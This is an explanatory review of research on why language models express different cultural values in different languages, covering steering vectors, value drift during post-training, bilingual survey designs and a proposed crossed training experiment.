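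This shows that the models have parts that matter for the culture texts and that the Wikipedia test doesn't pick out, but not that those parts contain culture apart from language, because each culture was paired with only one language. A neuron that responds to Persian poems and slang, but not to Persian encyclopedia articles, would count as purely cultural even if it only tracks style. Comparing Persian texts from Iran and Afghanistan would be a better test. Namazifard and Galke measured how well the models predicted text, so a "culture neuron" may have no effect on the values a model expresses.

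#### Overlap between cultures

Cultures may also overlap inside a model. In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about everyday life in 14 countries. They copied a model's internal numbers from the moment it answered into a second prompt that asked for a list of related cultural items. After a question about Greek holiday spots, for example, the list included Istanbul as well as Mykonos and Santorini.

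They then measured how much of one country's distinctive content also appeared in the lists for another. The overlap was uneven, and Western cultures dominated. Cultures with little training text seemed less affected, probably because the models had too little information about them to mix them up with others.

This seems to conflict with the finding that switching off one culture's neurons barely affected the others. The method may explain the difference, since Namazifard and Galke selected the neurons most specific to one culture and so left out any that several cultures share.

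A model can also contain the right information and not use it. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) traced knowledge of mythology through 18 open models and found that the errors came from suppression at the output stage rather than overlap between cultures. A model can have both problems. Either way, a model that gives American answers in Turkish may still have learned the Turkish ones.

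### Steering an answer without changing the language

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked models questions whose answers differ between the United States and another country, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They asked in English and in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey."

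An English prompt that named the country usually produced the local answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a local-language prompt that didn't. Adding one local word to the local-language prompt, such as a dish, a city or a currency, closed most of the gap. For example, a user who mentions lira in a Turkish prompt is in effect telling the model where she lives.

To find out how this works inside Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, they built a steering vector:

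steering vector = average internal numbers with "I live in Turkey" − average internal numbers without it

The researchers added this vector to the model's activations while it answered, without changing the prompt. A vector made from English prompts also worked in other languages.

| Country | Local language only | Vector from English prompts | Country named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Turkey | 56.0% | 69.9% | 91.3% |
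| Russia | 55.1% | 77.6% | 85.8% |
| France | 59.7% | 64.3% | 89.5% |
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 65.6% | 88.3% |

The figures are the share of local answers, and guessing would give about 50%. Steering with the vector raised that share a lot for Russia but little for France and Bangladesh, and naming the country always raised it more. In open-ended stories, though, steering produced less stereotyped results than naming the country.

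A vector could succeed just by making the model avoid American answers. To check for this, Veselovsky and colleagues tested a general-purpose vector, averaged over several countries, on questions with options from different cultures, and it still helped.

They also copied internal numbers from a Russian prompt into the model while it was processing the English version. This made the local answer more likely, and it worked in the same layers (successive stages of processing) as copying from a prompt that named the country. This is good evidence that the language of a prompt works partly as a hint about where the user lives. The negative interaction in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's data also suggests this. But language had a weaker effect than a stated country, and a vector made by subtracting the internal numbers for English prompts from those for Russian ones steered the model less well.

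#### Steering values

Steering can change the values a model expresses, as well as names and cities. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) moved three models along the two Inglehart–Welzel scales derived from the World Values Survey. The effect levelled off as the steering vector got stronger. Pushing a model along one scale also moved it along the other, so the vectors don't isolate a single value.

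Another way to steer a model is to break its internal numbers into many features that people can interpret, then strengthen some of them. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) used this approach and found that answers to prompts without a clear cultural setting defaulted to English-speaking cultures. Strengthening particular features brought out rarer local material.

Successful steering shows that an internal change is enough to alter an answer, but not that switching languages normally alters it through the same change. To test that, researchers could block the "I live in Turkey" direction while the model answers in Turkish. If the difference between the values it expresses in Turkish and English disappeared, the language would mainly be a clue to the country. Even then, the direction could come from text by Turks, by emigrants or by foreigners writing about Turkey.

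### Pretraining or post-training?

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven models of up to 70 billion parameters before and after post-training. All seven distinguished five kinds of moral concern internally before post-training, which then strengthened or weakened these distinctions. But a model can distinguish respect for authority from fairness without favouring either, so these distinctions alone don't show which values it favours.

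For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters repeatedly during post-training to track the views they expressed. Each test used 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", across 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The first step of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers, often quickly changed the views it expressed. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised its support for immigration by 15 points.

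These shifts matched the training examples. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, although neither dataset was meant to teach values.

Developers then train the model to prefer some answers over others. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this usually changes values little, because the preferred and rejected answers in popular datasets differ mainly in style. This understates the changes in some of their own results. On climate change, one common method raised the share of supportive answers by 20 points and another by 27, more than training on Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

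Researchers wrote pairs of answers that clearly disagreed. Training on pairs in which the preferred answer favoured immigration raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points with one method, by 15 with another and not at all with a third. Two companies could therefore train on the same preferences and end up with models that express different values.

The post-training examples were in English, and the study didn't test how pretraining affects values, so its results can't show why a model answers differently in Hindi. But together with *Helpfulness Hurts*, they suggest how a gap could arise without any influence from Indian writers. Suppose pretraining leaves a model at 5 on a ten-point scale in both languages. English examples then move its English answers to 7 but its Hindi answers to 6, because the effect only partly carries over. The model now looks more Indian in Hindi, but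 the gap comes entirely from the English examples.

Post-training can also reduce differences. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B before post-training with three later stages, asking each version to answer World Values Survey questions as people from 12 countries. It concluded that post-training erases variation between cultures. A finished model that gives much the same answers for every country may therefore have given more varied answers before post-training.

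### Do the results apply to the largest models?

The experiments with the most control over the training text use the smallest models. Choenni and colleagues ran most of their tests on a version of mT5 with 0.3 billion parameters, and the largest MAPLE model has 3 billion. Experiments on such small models can show that a cause can produce an effect, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect is in the models most people use.

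The influence of English text on other languages increased steadily as models grew from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, so the largest models probably share more of their values across languages than small ones do. Larger models are also better at using a stated country, as MAPLE's switching rates show. They may give fewer unstable answers too. If so, repeating the Bible and Quran experiment with them could give a clearer result, in which fewer answers change and the changes reflect what the texts say.

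Fine-tuning a model on a text may also exaggerate the text's influence, as adding articles late in training may have done in the Llama 2 experiment. In pretraining, developers mix the Bible with billions of other pages, so its effect may be far smaller.

The findings about post-training may carry over better, because developers of large models use similar methods. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and others that found the same pattern for the safety properties of Google's Gemini, where imitating example answers was again the most important step. Although this result concerns safety rather than cultural values, it comes from a commercial model.

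## How would one design a study that separates the sources?

Researchers who study people and those who study language models face the same problem. Students in Beijing and students in Britain differ in language, country and upbringing, so a gap between their answers could come from any of these. Psychologists and economists have found ways to vary one while holding others fixed, and similar designs can be used to study language models.

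### Bilinguals who answer in a random language

One design gives bilingual people the same questionnaire in a randomly assigned language. Clist and Hong (2023) used this design in *Do international students learn foreign preferences?*, with Chinese students at a British university. Each student had an equal chance of getting the survey in Mandarin or English, and it asked 19 questions on subjects such as trust, patience and cheating. For comparison, students in Beijing answered in Mandarin, and non-Chinese students in Britain answered in English.

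| Groups compared | What differs | Average difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---:|
| Chinese students in Britain, Mandarin or English survey | Language | 0.40 |
| Students in Beijing and Chinese students in Britain, both in Mandarin | Location | 0.12 |
| Chinese and other students in Britain, both in English | Nationality | 0.42 |
| Students in Beijing and non-Chinese students in Britain | All three | 0.39 |

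Only the language difference is clearly causal, because language was assigned at random. The students who went to Britain chose to go, and may have differed from those in Beijing before they left.

For any one question, the gap between Beijing and Britain is the sum of the other three signed differences. Yet the average sizes of those three add up to 0.94, compared with 0.39 for the full gap, so they must often offset each other. A small gap between a model's answers in two languages could hide large effects in the same way.

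The Chinese students resembled students in Beijing when they answered in Mandarin, but resembled neither them nor British students when they answered in English. Clist and Hong think that English weakened the influence of a Chinese identity without adding a British one. Likewise, a model prompted in Arabic could give answers that differ from its English ones without being any closer to those of Egyptians.

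How people learned their languages may matter too. *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (Ji, Zhang and Nisbett, 2004) gave Chinese bilinguals a word-pairing task like the one that Hu and colleagues gave to models. People from mainland China and Taiwan chose pairs linked by a relationship, such as squirrel and tree, more often when tested in Chinese than in English. The test language made no difference for people from Hong Kong and Singapore, who usually learn English much earlier.

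The design assumes that both versions of the questionnaire ask the same thing. Ji and colleagues point out that Chinese has two words for "pride", one usually negative and one always positive. Both translate back into English as "pride", so back-translation wouldn't reveal which one the Chinese version used.

Even when a study isolates the effect of language, it doesn't show which feature of the language caused it. In *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, Pérez and Tavits randomly assigned Estonian–Russian bilinguals to an interview in one of the two languages. Estonian doesn't require speakers to mark the future, and people interviewed in it were more supportive of policies with distant benefits. Pérez and Tavits attribute the difference to grammar, but an interview in Estonian may also bring to mind different schools, news and politicians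 than one in Russian. Clist and Hong found no significant effect of language on patience when comparing Mandarin and English, which differ similarly in how they mark the future.

The equivalent for models is to ask one model the same questions in both languages. This is easier than with people, because a model can answer every question in both without remembering its earlier answers.

### Neighbours across a language border

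At Switzerland's language border, the share of people who speak French, Italian or Romansh falls from over 80% to under 20% within five kilometres. Parts of the border run through cantons (Swiss states), so neighbours who speak different languages live under the same laws. *Culture, Work Attitudes, and Job Search* (Eugster, Lalive and colleagues, 2017) found that unemployed men on the French and Italian side took almost seven weeks (about 22%) longer to find work than those on the German side. In a 1997 survey, 77% of German speakers but only 52% of French and Italian speakers said they would enjoy having a paid job even if they didn't need the money.

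This design assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the border. Eugster and colleagues checked for other differences and found that wages and vacancies were similar on both sides. The gap was just as large among workers who spoke the other region's language, and it didn't differ significantly between Protestant and Catholic cantons.

However, the community changes at the border along with the language. Brügger, Lalive and colleagues (2011), in *The demand for social insurance*, found that voters on the French and Italian side were more willing to expand social insurance. They name separate media and differences in ideology as possible reasons.

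To copy this design, researchers could collect Swiss articles in French and German about the same referendum, translate both sets into English, and train one model on each. Because both sets would be in English and about the same country, any difference in the models' answers would come from the two communities of writers or from a change that translation made to only one set.

### The children of immigrants

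Fogli and Fernandez (2009), in *Culture*, studied American women whose parents had immigrated. The women all lived under American laws and in the same economy, but their families came from countries with different ideas about women's roles. They worked more if women in their ancestral country had worked more in the past, and had more children if the birth rate there had been higher.

The result depends on the assumption that families from different countries don't also differ in other things that affect work, such as wealth. It is also less solid for work than for children. A later reproduction, also titled *Culture*, confirmed the original calculations but did not find the same result on work in other samples of the same population. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Migration and the Epidemiological Approach*, note that many studies of this kind use self-reported ancestry. People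 who mention a foreign ancestor may have kept more of the ancestral culture than those who don't, which would lead these studies to overestimate its influence.

To study models, researchers could compare English text by Americans of Mexican and Korean descent. But writers found through the "about me" pages of their websites are probably not typical, because they chose to mention their family's origin.

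### Step one: fix the question

Nobody has published a study that separates all of these sources for a language model. The four steps below combine methods that researchers have used separately. The combination is untested, and so is the choice of languages and countries.

If a model favours obedience more in French than in English, the study would estimate how much of that gap comes from each feature of the training text: the language itself, the writers' language community, their country, whether they live there, and whether the text is a translation. Testing whether the French answers match any country's survey results would need a separate comparison.

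Canada and Cameroon are useful here because English and French are official languages in both, so researchers can find people from each country who write in each language. With English and Persian, they would struggle to find enough English text by people in Iran. Cameroonians who write in either language have usually had more schooling than other Cameroonians, so the study can trace an answer to Cameroonian writers but not to Cameroonians in general.

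### Step two: build matched training texts

The training texts vary in four ways:

- the language on the page (English or French)
- the language the author wrote in (English or French)
- the author's country of origin (Canada or Cameroon)
- the author's residence (in that country or abroad)

The study needs one corpus for each of the 16 combinations. A text is native if it is in the language its author wrote it in, and translated otherwise.

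Translations are more useful when the study treats a text's language and its author's community as separate variables. Suppose a Canadian writes an essay in English and somebody translates it into French. The translation is in the same language as text originally written in French, but its author belongs to the English-speaking community. If a model trained on such translations answers like one trained on the English originals, the authors matter more than the language of the text.

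Researchers would collect only eight sets of originals and use each set twice, once as written and once in translation. Comparing the two versions resembles the random assignment of bilinguals, because the authors and their opinions stay the same. Comparing French-speaking with English-speaking Canadians resembles the Swiss border study. Comparing Canadians abroad with Cameroonians abroad comes closest to the study of immigrants' children, if both groups have settled in the same places.

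The eight sets of originals should match in topic, date and formality. Researchers might use personal essays about family life from the same five years and exclude official documents from every set. Formality could matter a lot in small models. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares models trained on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with models trained on a mixture that includes speech to children. It notes that a corpus's style has more influence when the corpus makes up most of a model's training data.

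Matching also removes a real source of differences. If French speakers write more about family than English speakers do, a commercial model learns from that imbalance, but models trained on matched text don't. Researchers should therefore train two more models, one on unmatched French text and one on unmatched English text, to see how much the usual mix of topics adds to the gap.

#### Translation quality

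Translating training text can change what a model learns even if the translation preserves the opinions in the text. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) trained small models on English text machine-translated from different languages. The source language affected what the models learned, and models predicted ordinary English better when the translations were better.

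The same translation system should therefore handle both directions, and bilingual readers should check a sample of each. Researchers could also translate some French essays into English and back into French. These would have the same authors and final language as the originals, so any difference in a model's answers would come from translation.

#### Training the models

A model trained only on French essays couldn't understand English questions. Every model should therefore start from the same base, trained on English and French text with few opinions in it, such as manuals and weather reports. Researchers would train a separate copy of the base on each corpus. All copies would then get the same short post-training in both languages, just enough to make them answer questions.

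In the closest published experiment, *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models either on English alone or on English and one of eight other languages. They then measured where each model placed 1,000 English concepts, such as "wedding dress", between opposites such as red and white or individual and collective.

A bilingual model differs from an English-only one in more than the second language, because it gets either less English or more training overall. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore made one comparison with equal amounts of English and another with equal total training, and ran each with both shared and separate English documents. In all four comparisons, adding a language moved the English concepts more than changing the random starting point of training did.

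French text may change a model's English answers as well as its French ones, so researchers need to test every model in both languages. But the experiment doesn't show that the models' values changed. The models were too small to answer a questionnaire meaningfully, and the text in the second language came from different writers and covered different topics.

Random variation between training runs needs measuring. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), a paper on a set of Icelandic models, reports training one large model twice with the same recipe and random seed. The two versions scored almost the same on several tasks but differed by 3.1 points on judging whether sentences were acceptable. With only one model per corpus, researchers could mistake such a difference for an effect of the text. Three runs for each of the 16 corpora would make 48 models.

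### Step three: repeat the test at the prompt

Each model answers, say, 40 value questions in English and French. Independent writers produce at least four versions of every question in each language. Half of the questions should be written first in French, so that English isn't always the original.

The study needs several wordings of each question in every condition, including several translations into each language. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), JEV judged 1,000 complaints, each rewritten by two language models in the style of 36 different characters. Character effects that held for both rewriting models accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in JEV's judgements of the same complaint. Another 38.9% could have come from either the characters or the particular wording, and the study couldn't separate the two because each model wrote only one version of each complaint per character.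 With only one translation per question, a study couldn't separate the effect of the language from the effect of that translation's wording.

Some prompts should also name Canada or Cameroon, as in the four-prompt designs, while others should use Canadian or Cameroonian French or English without naming a country. If a prompt describes a person who should answer, the description and the question can be in different languages, as in Asseri and Asseri's test of JEV.

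A control group would show whether the cues work as intended. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* reports that students explained behaviour differently depending on whether they had seen reminders of Chinese or American culture. The control group, adults born before China opened up in 1978, showed no sign of having two cultures. For language models, the controls would be models trained on no Cameroonian essays. If Cameroonian French changes the control models' answers as much as it changes those of the models trained on the essays, the cause may be its informality or something in the shared base model rather than the essays.

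*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures variation across 10 random seeds and 30 wordings, but it defines the cultural signal as the spread between different models' answers, and that spread could reflect developers' choices. In the study proposed here, researchers know how the training texts differ, so they don't have to infer culture from differences between models.

The usual checks for option order, refusals and biased judge models apply here as well.

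### Step four: fit a statistical model

The next step is to estimate all the effects together. For prompts that contain no country label, the equation is:

y = μ + β_Q Q + β_L L + β_O O + β_C C + β_A A + interactions + u + v + w + e

The symbols mean:

- y: one answer, from 1 to 10
- μ: the average answer
- Q: the language of the question
- L: the language on the page in the training text
- O: the language its author wrote in
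- C: the author's country of origin
- A: the author's residence
- β: the average change in the answer when the factor named beside it changes
- u: how far this question's answers usually lie from the average
- v: the same for this paraphrase
- w: the same for this training run
- e: whatever variation is left

Each factor takes the value +½ or −½. For example, C is +½ for Cameroonians and −½ for Canadians, so β_C is the average difference between models trained on Cameroonians' texts and models trained on Canadians' texts. Q, L and O are +½ for French and −½ for English, and A is +½ for people abroad.

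An interaction term is a coefficient times the product of two or more factors. The product of L and O is positive for native text and negative for translated text, so its coefficient measures the effect of translation itself. For the other prompts, researchers would add terms for the country label and the language variety.

The terms u, v and w prevent the researchers from treating every answer as independent evidence. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the error they guard against, the fixed-effect fallacy. If researchers leave out one source of random variation, it is counted as part of another, and the effects look larger or more certain than they are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests also letting an effect vary by question, since French might, for example,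 raise support for obedience but not for divorce.

More questions, paraphrases and runs reduce random error. But as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains, repeating a test doesn't remove the influence of fixed choices, such as which model to test. A study based on one architecture would still need to be repeated with another.

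Crossing the factors uses the models efficiently, because every model helps to estimate every effect. Suppose a model's average answer varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. Comparing three models with three others gives a standard error of 0.3 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.24. In the crossed design, each factor divides the 48 models into two groups of 24, so the standard error is 0.3 × √(1/24 + 1/24), or about 0.09.

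### Dividing a gap

The experiment shows how much each feature of a text changes an answer. To explain the gap in a commercial model, researchers also need to know how common each feature is in its French and English training text:

contribution = effect × (share of French text − share of English text)

The numbers in this example are all invented. A commercial model's average answer about obedience is 6.6 in French and 5.4 in English, a gap of 1.2 points.

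| Source | Effect | Share of French text | Share of English text | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Question is in French | +0.2 | – | – | +0.20 |
| Text is in French | +0.1 | 100% | 0% | +0.10 |
| Author wrote in French | +0.5 | 75% | 5% | +0.35 |
| Author is from Cameroon | +1.5 | 30% | 10% | +0.30 |
| Author lives abroad | −0.5 | 20% | 10% | −0.05 |
| Text is a translation | +0.5 | 25% | 5% | +0.10 |
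| **Explained** | | | | **+1.00** |
| **Unexplained** | | | | **+0.20** |

The author's country has by far the largest effect, but it accounts for only a quarter of the gap because most of the text in both languages comes from Canadians. The unexplained 0.2 could come from the commercial model's post-training, the ordinary mix of topics, or interactions.

The shares may be less certain than the effects, because developers rarely publish their training data and the usual methods of locating writers are error-prone. If Cameroonians wrote 15% of the French text instead of 30%, their contribution would fall from 0.30 to 0.075. Researchers should therefore report a range for each contribution.

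The calculation also assumes that French text affects only French answers. If 40% of each text effect carried over to the other language, the text's contributions would shrink by 40%. Researchers can estimate the carryover from the interactions between question language and the other factors, since every model answers in both languages.

### When a gap has no unique division

Interactions can make it impossible to say how much of a gap belongs to each source. Suppose models give these average answers, again invented, after training on native text by four groups of writers:

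| | Wrote in English | Wrote in French |
|---|---:|---:|
| From Canada | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| From Cameroon | 5.4 | 6.6 |

The gap between English-writing Canadians and French-writing Cameroonians is 1.6 points. If researchers change the country first, country accounts for 0.4 points and language for the remaining 1.2. If they change the language first, language accounts for 0.2 points and country for 1.4. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because one point of the gap appears only when both factors change and can't be attributed to either alone.

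A common solution is to average the two orders, which attributes 0.9 points to the country and 0.7 to the language. This convention is reasonable, but the data don't require it. Reporting the four averages, or listing the interaction as a separate source, is more informative.

These factors are likely to interact in practice. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested how far the prompt's language, a national persona and the developer's country brought models' answers closer to those of Chinese and American people. On a questionnaire about morality, a matching persona worked better when the developer was from the same country. On the World Values Survey, it worked worse on average, although a matching language helped. A single figure for the effect of a persona would hide these differences.

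Interactions between factors are also harder to measure. With 48 models, each two-factor interaction compares four groups of 12, so its standard error is about 0.17, twice that of a main effect. Researchers would need about four times as many models to measure an interaction as precisely as a main effect.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers should write down their predictions before they train any models. These are the results that would support each explanation of a gap between French and English answers:

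| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Writers' country | Replacing Canadian with Cameroonian text changes the answers, even within one language |
| Writers' language community | Texts by French and English writers from one country have different effects, even after translation into the same language |
| Emigration | Texts by people at home and abroad have different effects, mainly on questions where the two groups disagree in surveys |
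| Translation | Translating texts into another language and back changes the answers |
| The language itself | The same documents have different effects in French and English, and translation errors can't explain it |
| Mix of topics | The gap is large with ordinary text and small with matched text |
| Post-training | Models with the same pretraining show a gap only after certain kinds of post-training |
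| A clue to where the user lives | The gap shrinks when both prompts name the same country |
| Wording of the questions | The gap changes size or direction with new, independent translations |
| Poor fluency | Answers are more scattered in one language, and the gap shrinks after more training on neutral text in it |
| Chance | Training runs on the same text differ as much as the two languages do |

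Several of these explanations can be true at once, and some results fit more than one. For example, if a gap shrinks when the prompt names Cameroon, that suggests the model had inferred the country from the language. But the country label could also be strong enough to override differences that came from post-training. Repeating the test on a version of the model from before post-training would help distinguish the two.

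### Cost and missing texts

Computing power is not the main obstacle. The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training 48 copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens each would take about a third as much compute as training one of the 1-billion-parameter MAPLE models, which Mukherjee and colleagues trained on 41.9 billion tokens. The shared base model would take more, but researchers need to train it only once.

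Finding the text is harder. Eight sets of originals at 100 million tokens each would require 800 million tokens by writers whose country, residence and language the researchers know. English-speaking Cameroonians abroad probably haven't published 100 million tokens of essays about family life. Since all the corpora must be the same size, the group with the least text limits the size of every corpus. Smaller corpora might be enough, because 6,400 scripted news articles clearly changed Llama 2's answers about China. Paying people to write essays would fill gaps, but they may express themselves differently when they write for researchers.

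If a combination is missing, the statistical model can produce an estimate for it only by assuming that the factors don't interact. Suppose there are no French essays by Cameroonians abroad. The model would add the usual effect of living abroad to the average for French-writing Cameroonians at home. That would be wrong if emigration changes French speakers more than English speakers, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

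Many existing studies lack most combinations of language and country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* can compare countries that share Arabic, English or Spanish. But it takes each country's survey answers in only one language, so it can't separate the effect of Hindi from that of India, or the effect of Russian from that of Russia.

### Cheaper designs

Researchers could train models on only half of the 16 corpora. If they choose the eight in which an even number of the four factors have the value +½, each factor still divides the corpora into two equal groups. But some interactions could no longer be separated. For example, the effect of translation would be mixed up with any tendency for the writers' country to matter more among emigrants. A team that cares about translation should therefore use all 16 corpora, or drop another factor instead.

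Dropping language as a variable reduces the work most. An English-only study would need just four corpora, covering Canadians and Cameroonians at home and abroad, and no translation. It could show whether the writers' country and residence matter, but not how much of a gap between languages they explain.

Researchers could also measure the positions of concepts such as "obedience" in models that are too small to answer questions, as in *Double Trouble*. This takes little enough compute to repeat many times, but researchers would still have to show that these positions predict the answers of larger models.

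Teams that can't train models can still narrow down the explanations. Jeripity Venkata's audit of prompt languages and country labels took only 840 requests. With an open model such as OLMo, researchers can compare answers before and after post-training and search the training data for matching phrases. In *One Model, Many Morals*, however, the matches came mostly from the model's reasoning and explanations, less from its final moral judgements. Phrase searches may therefore be more useful for finding documents to test in a training experiment than for explaining the values.
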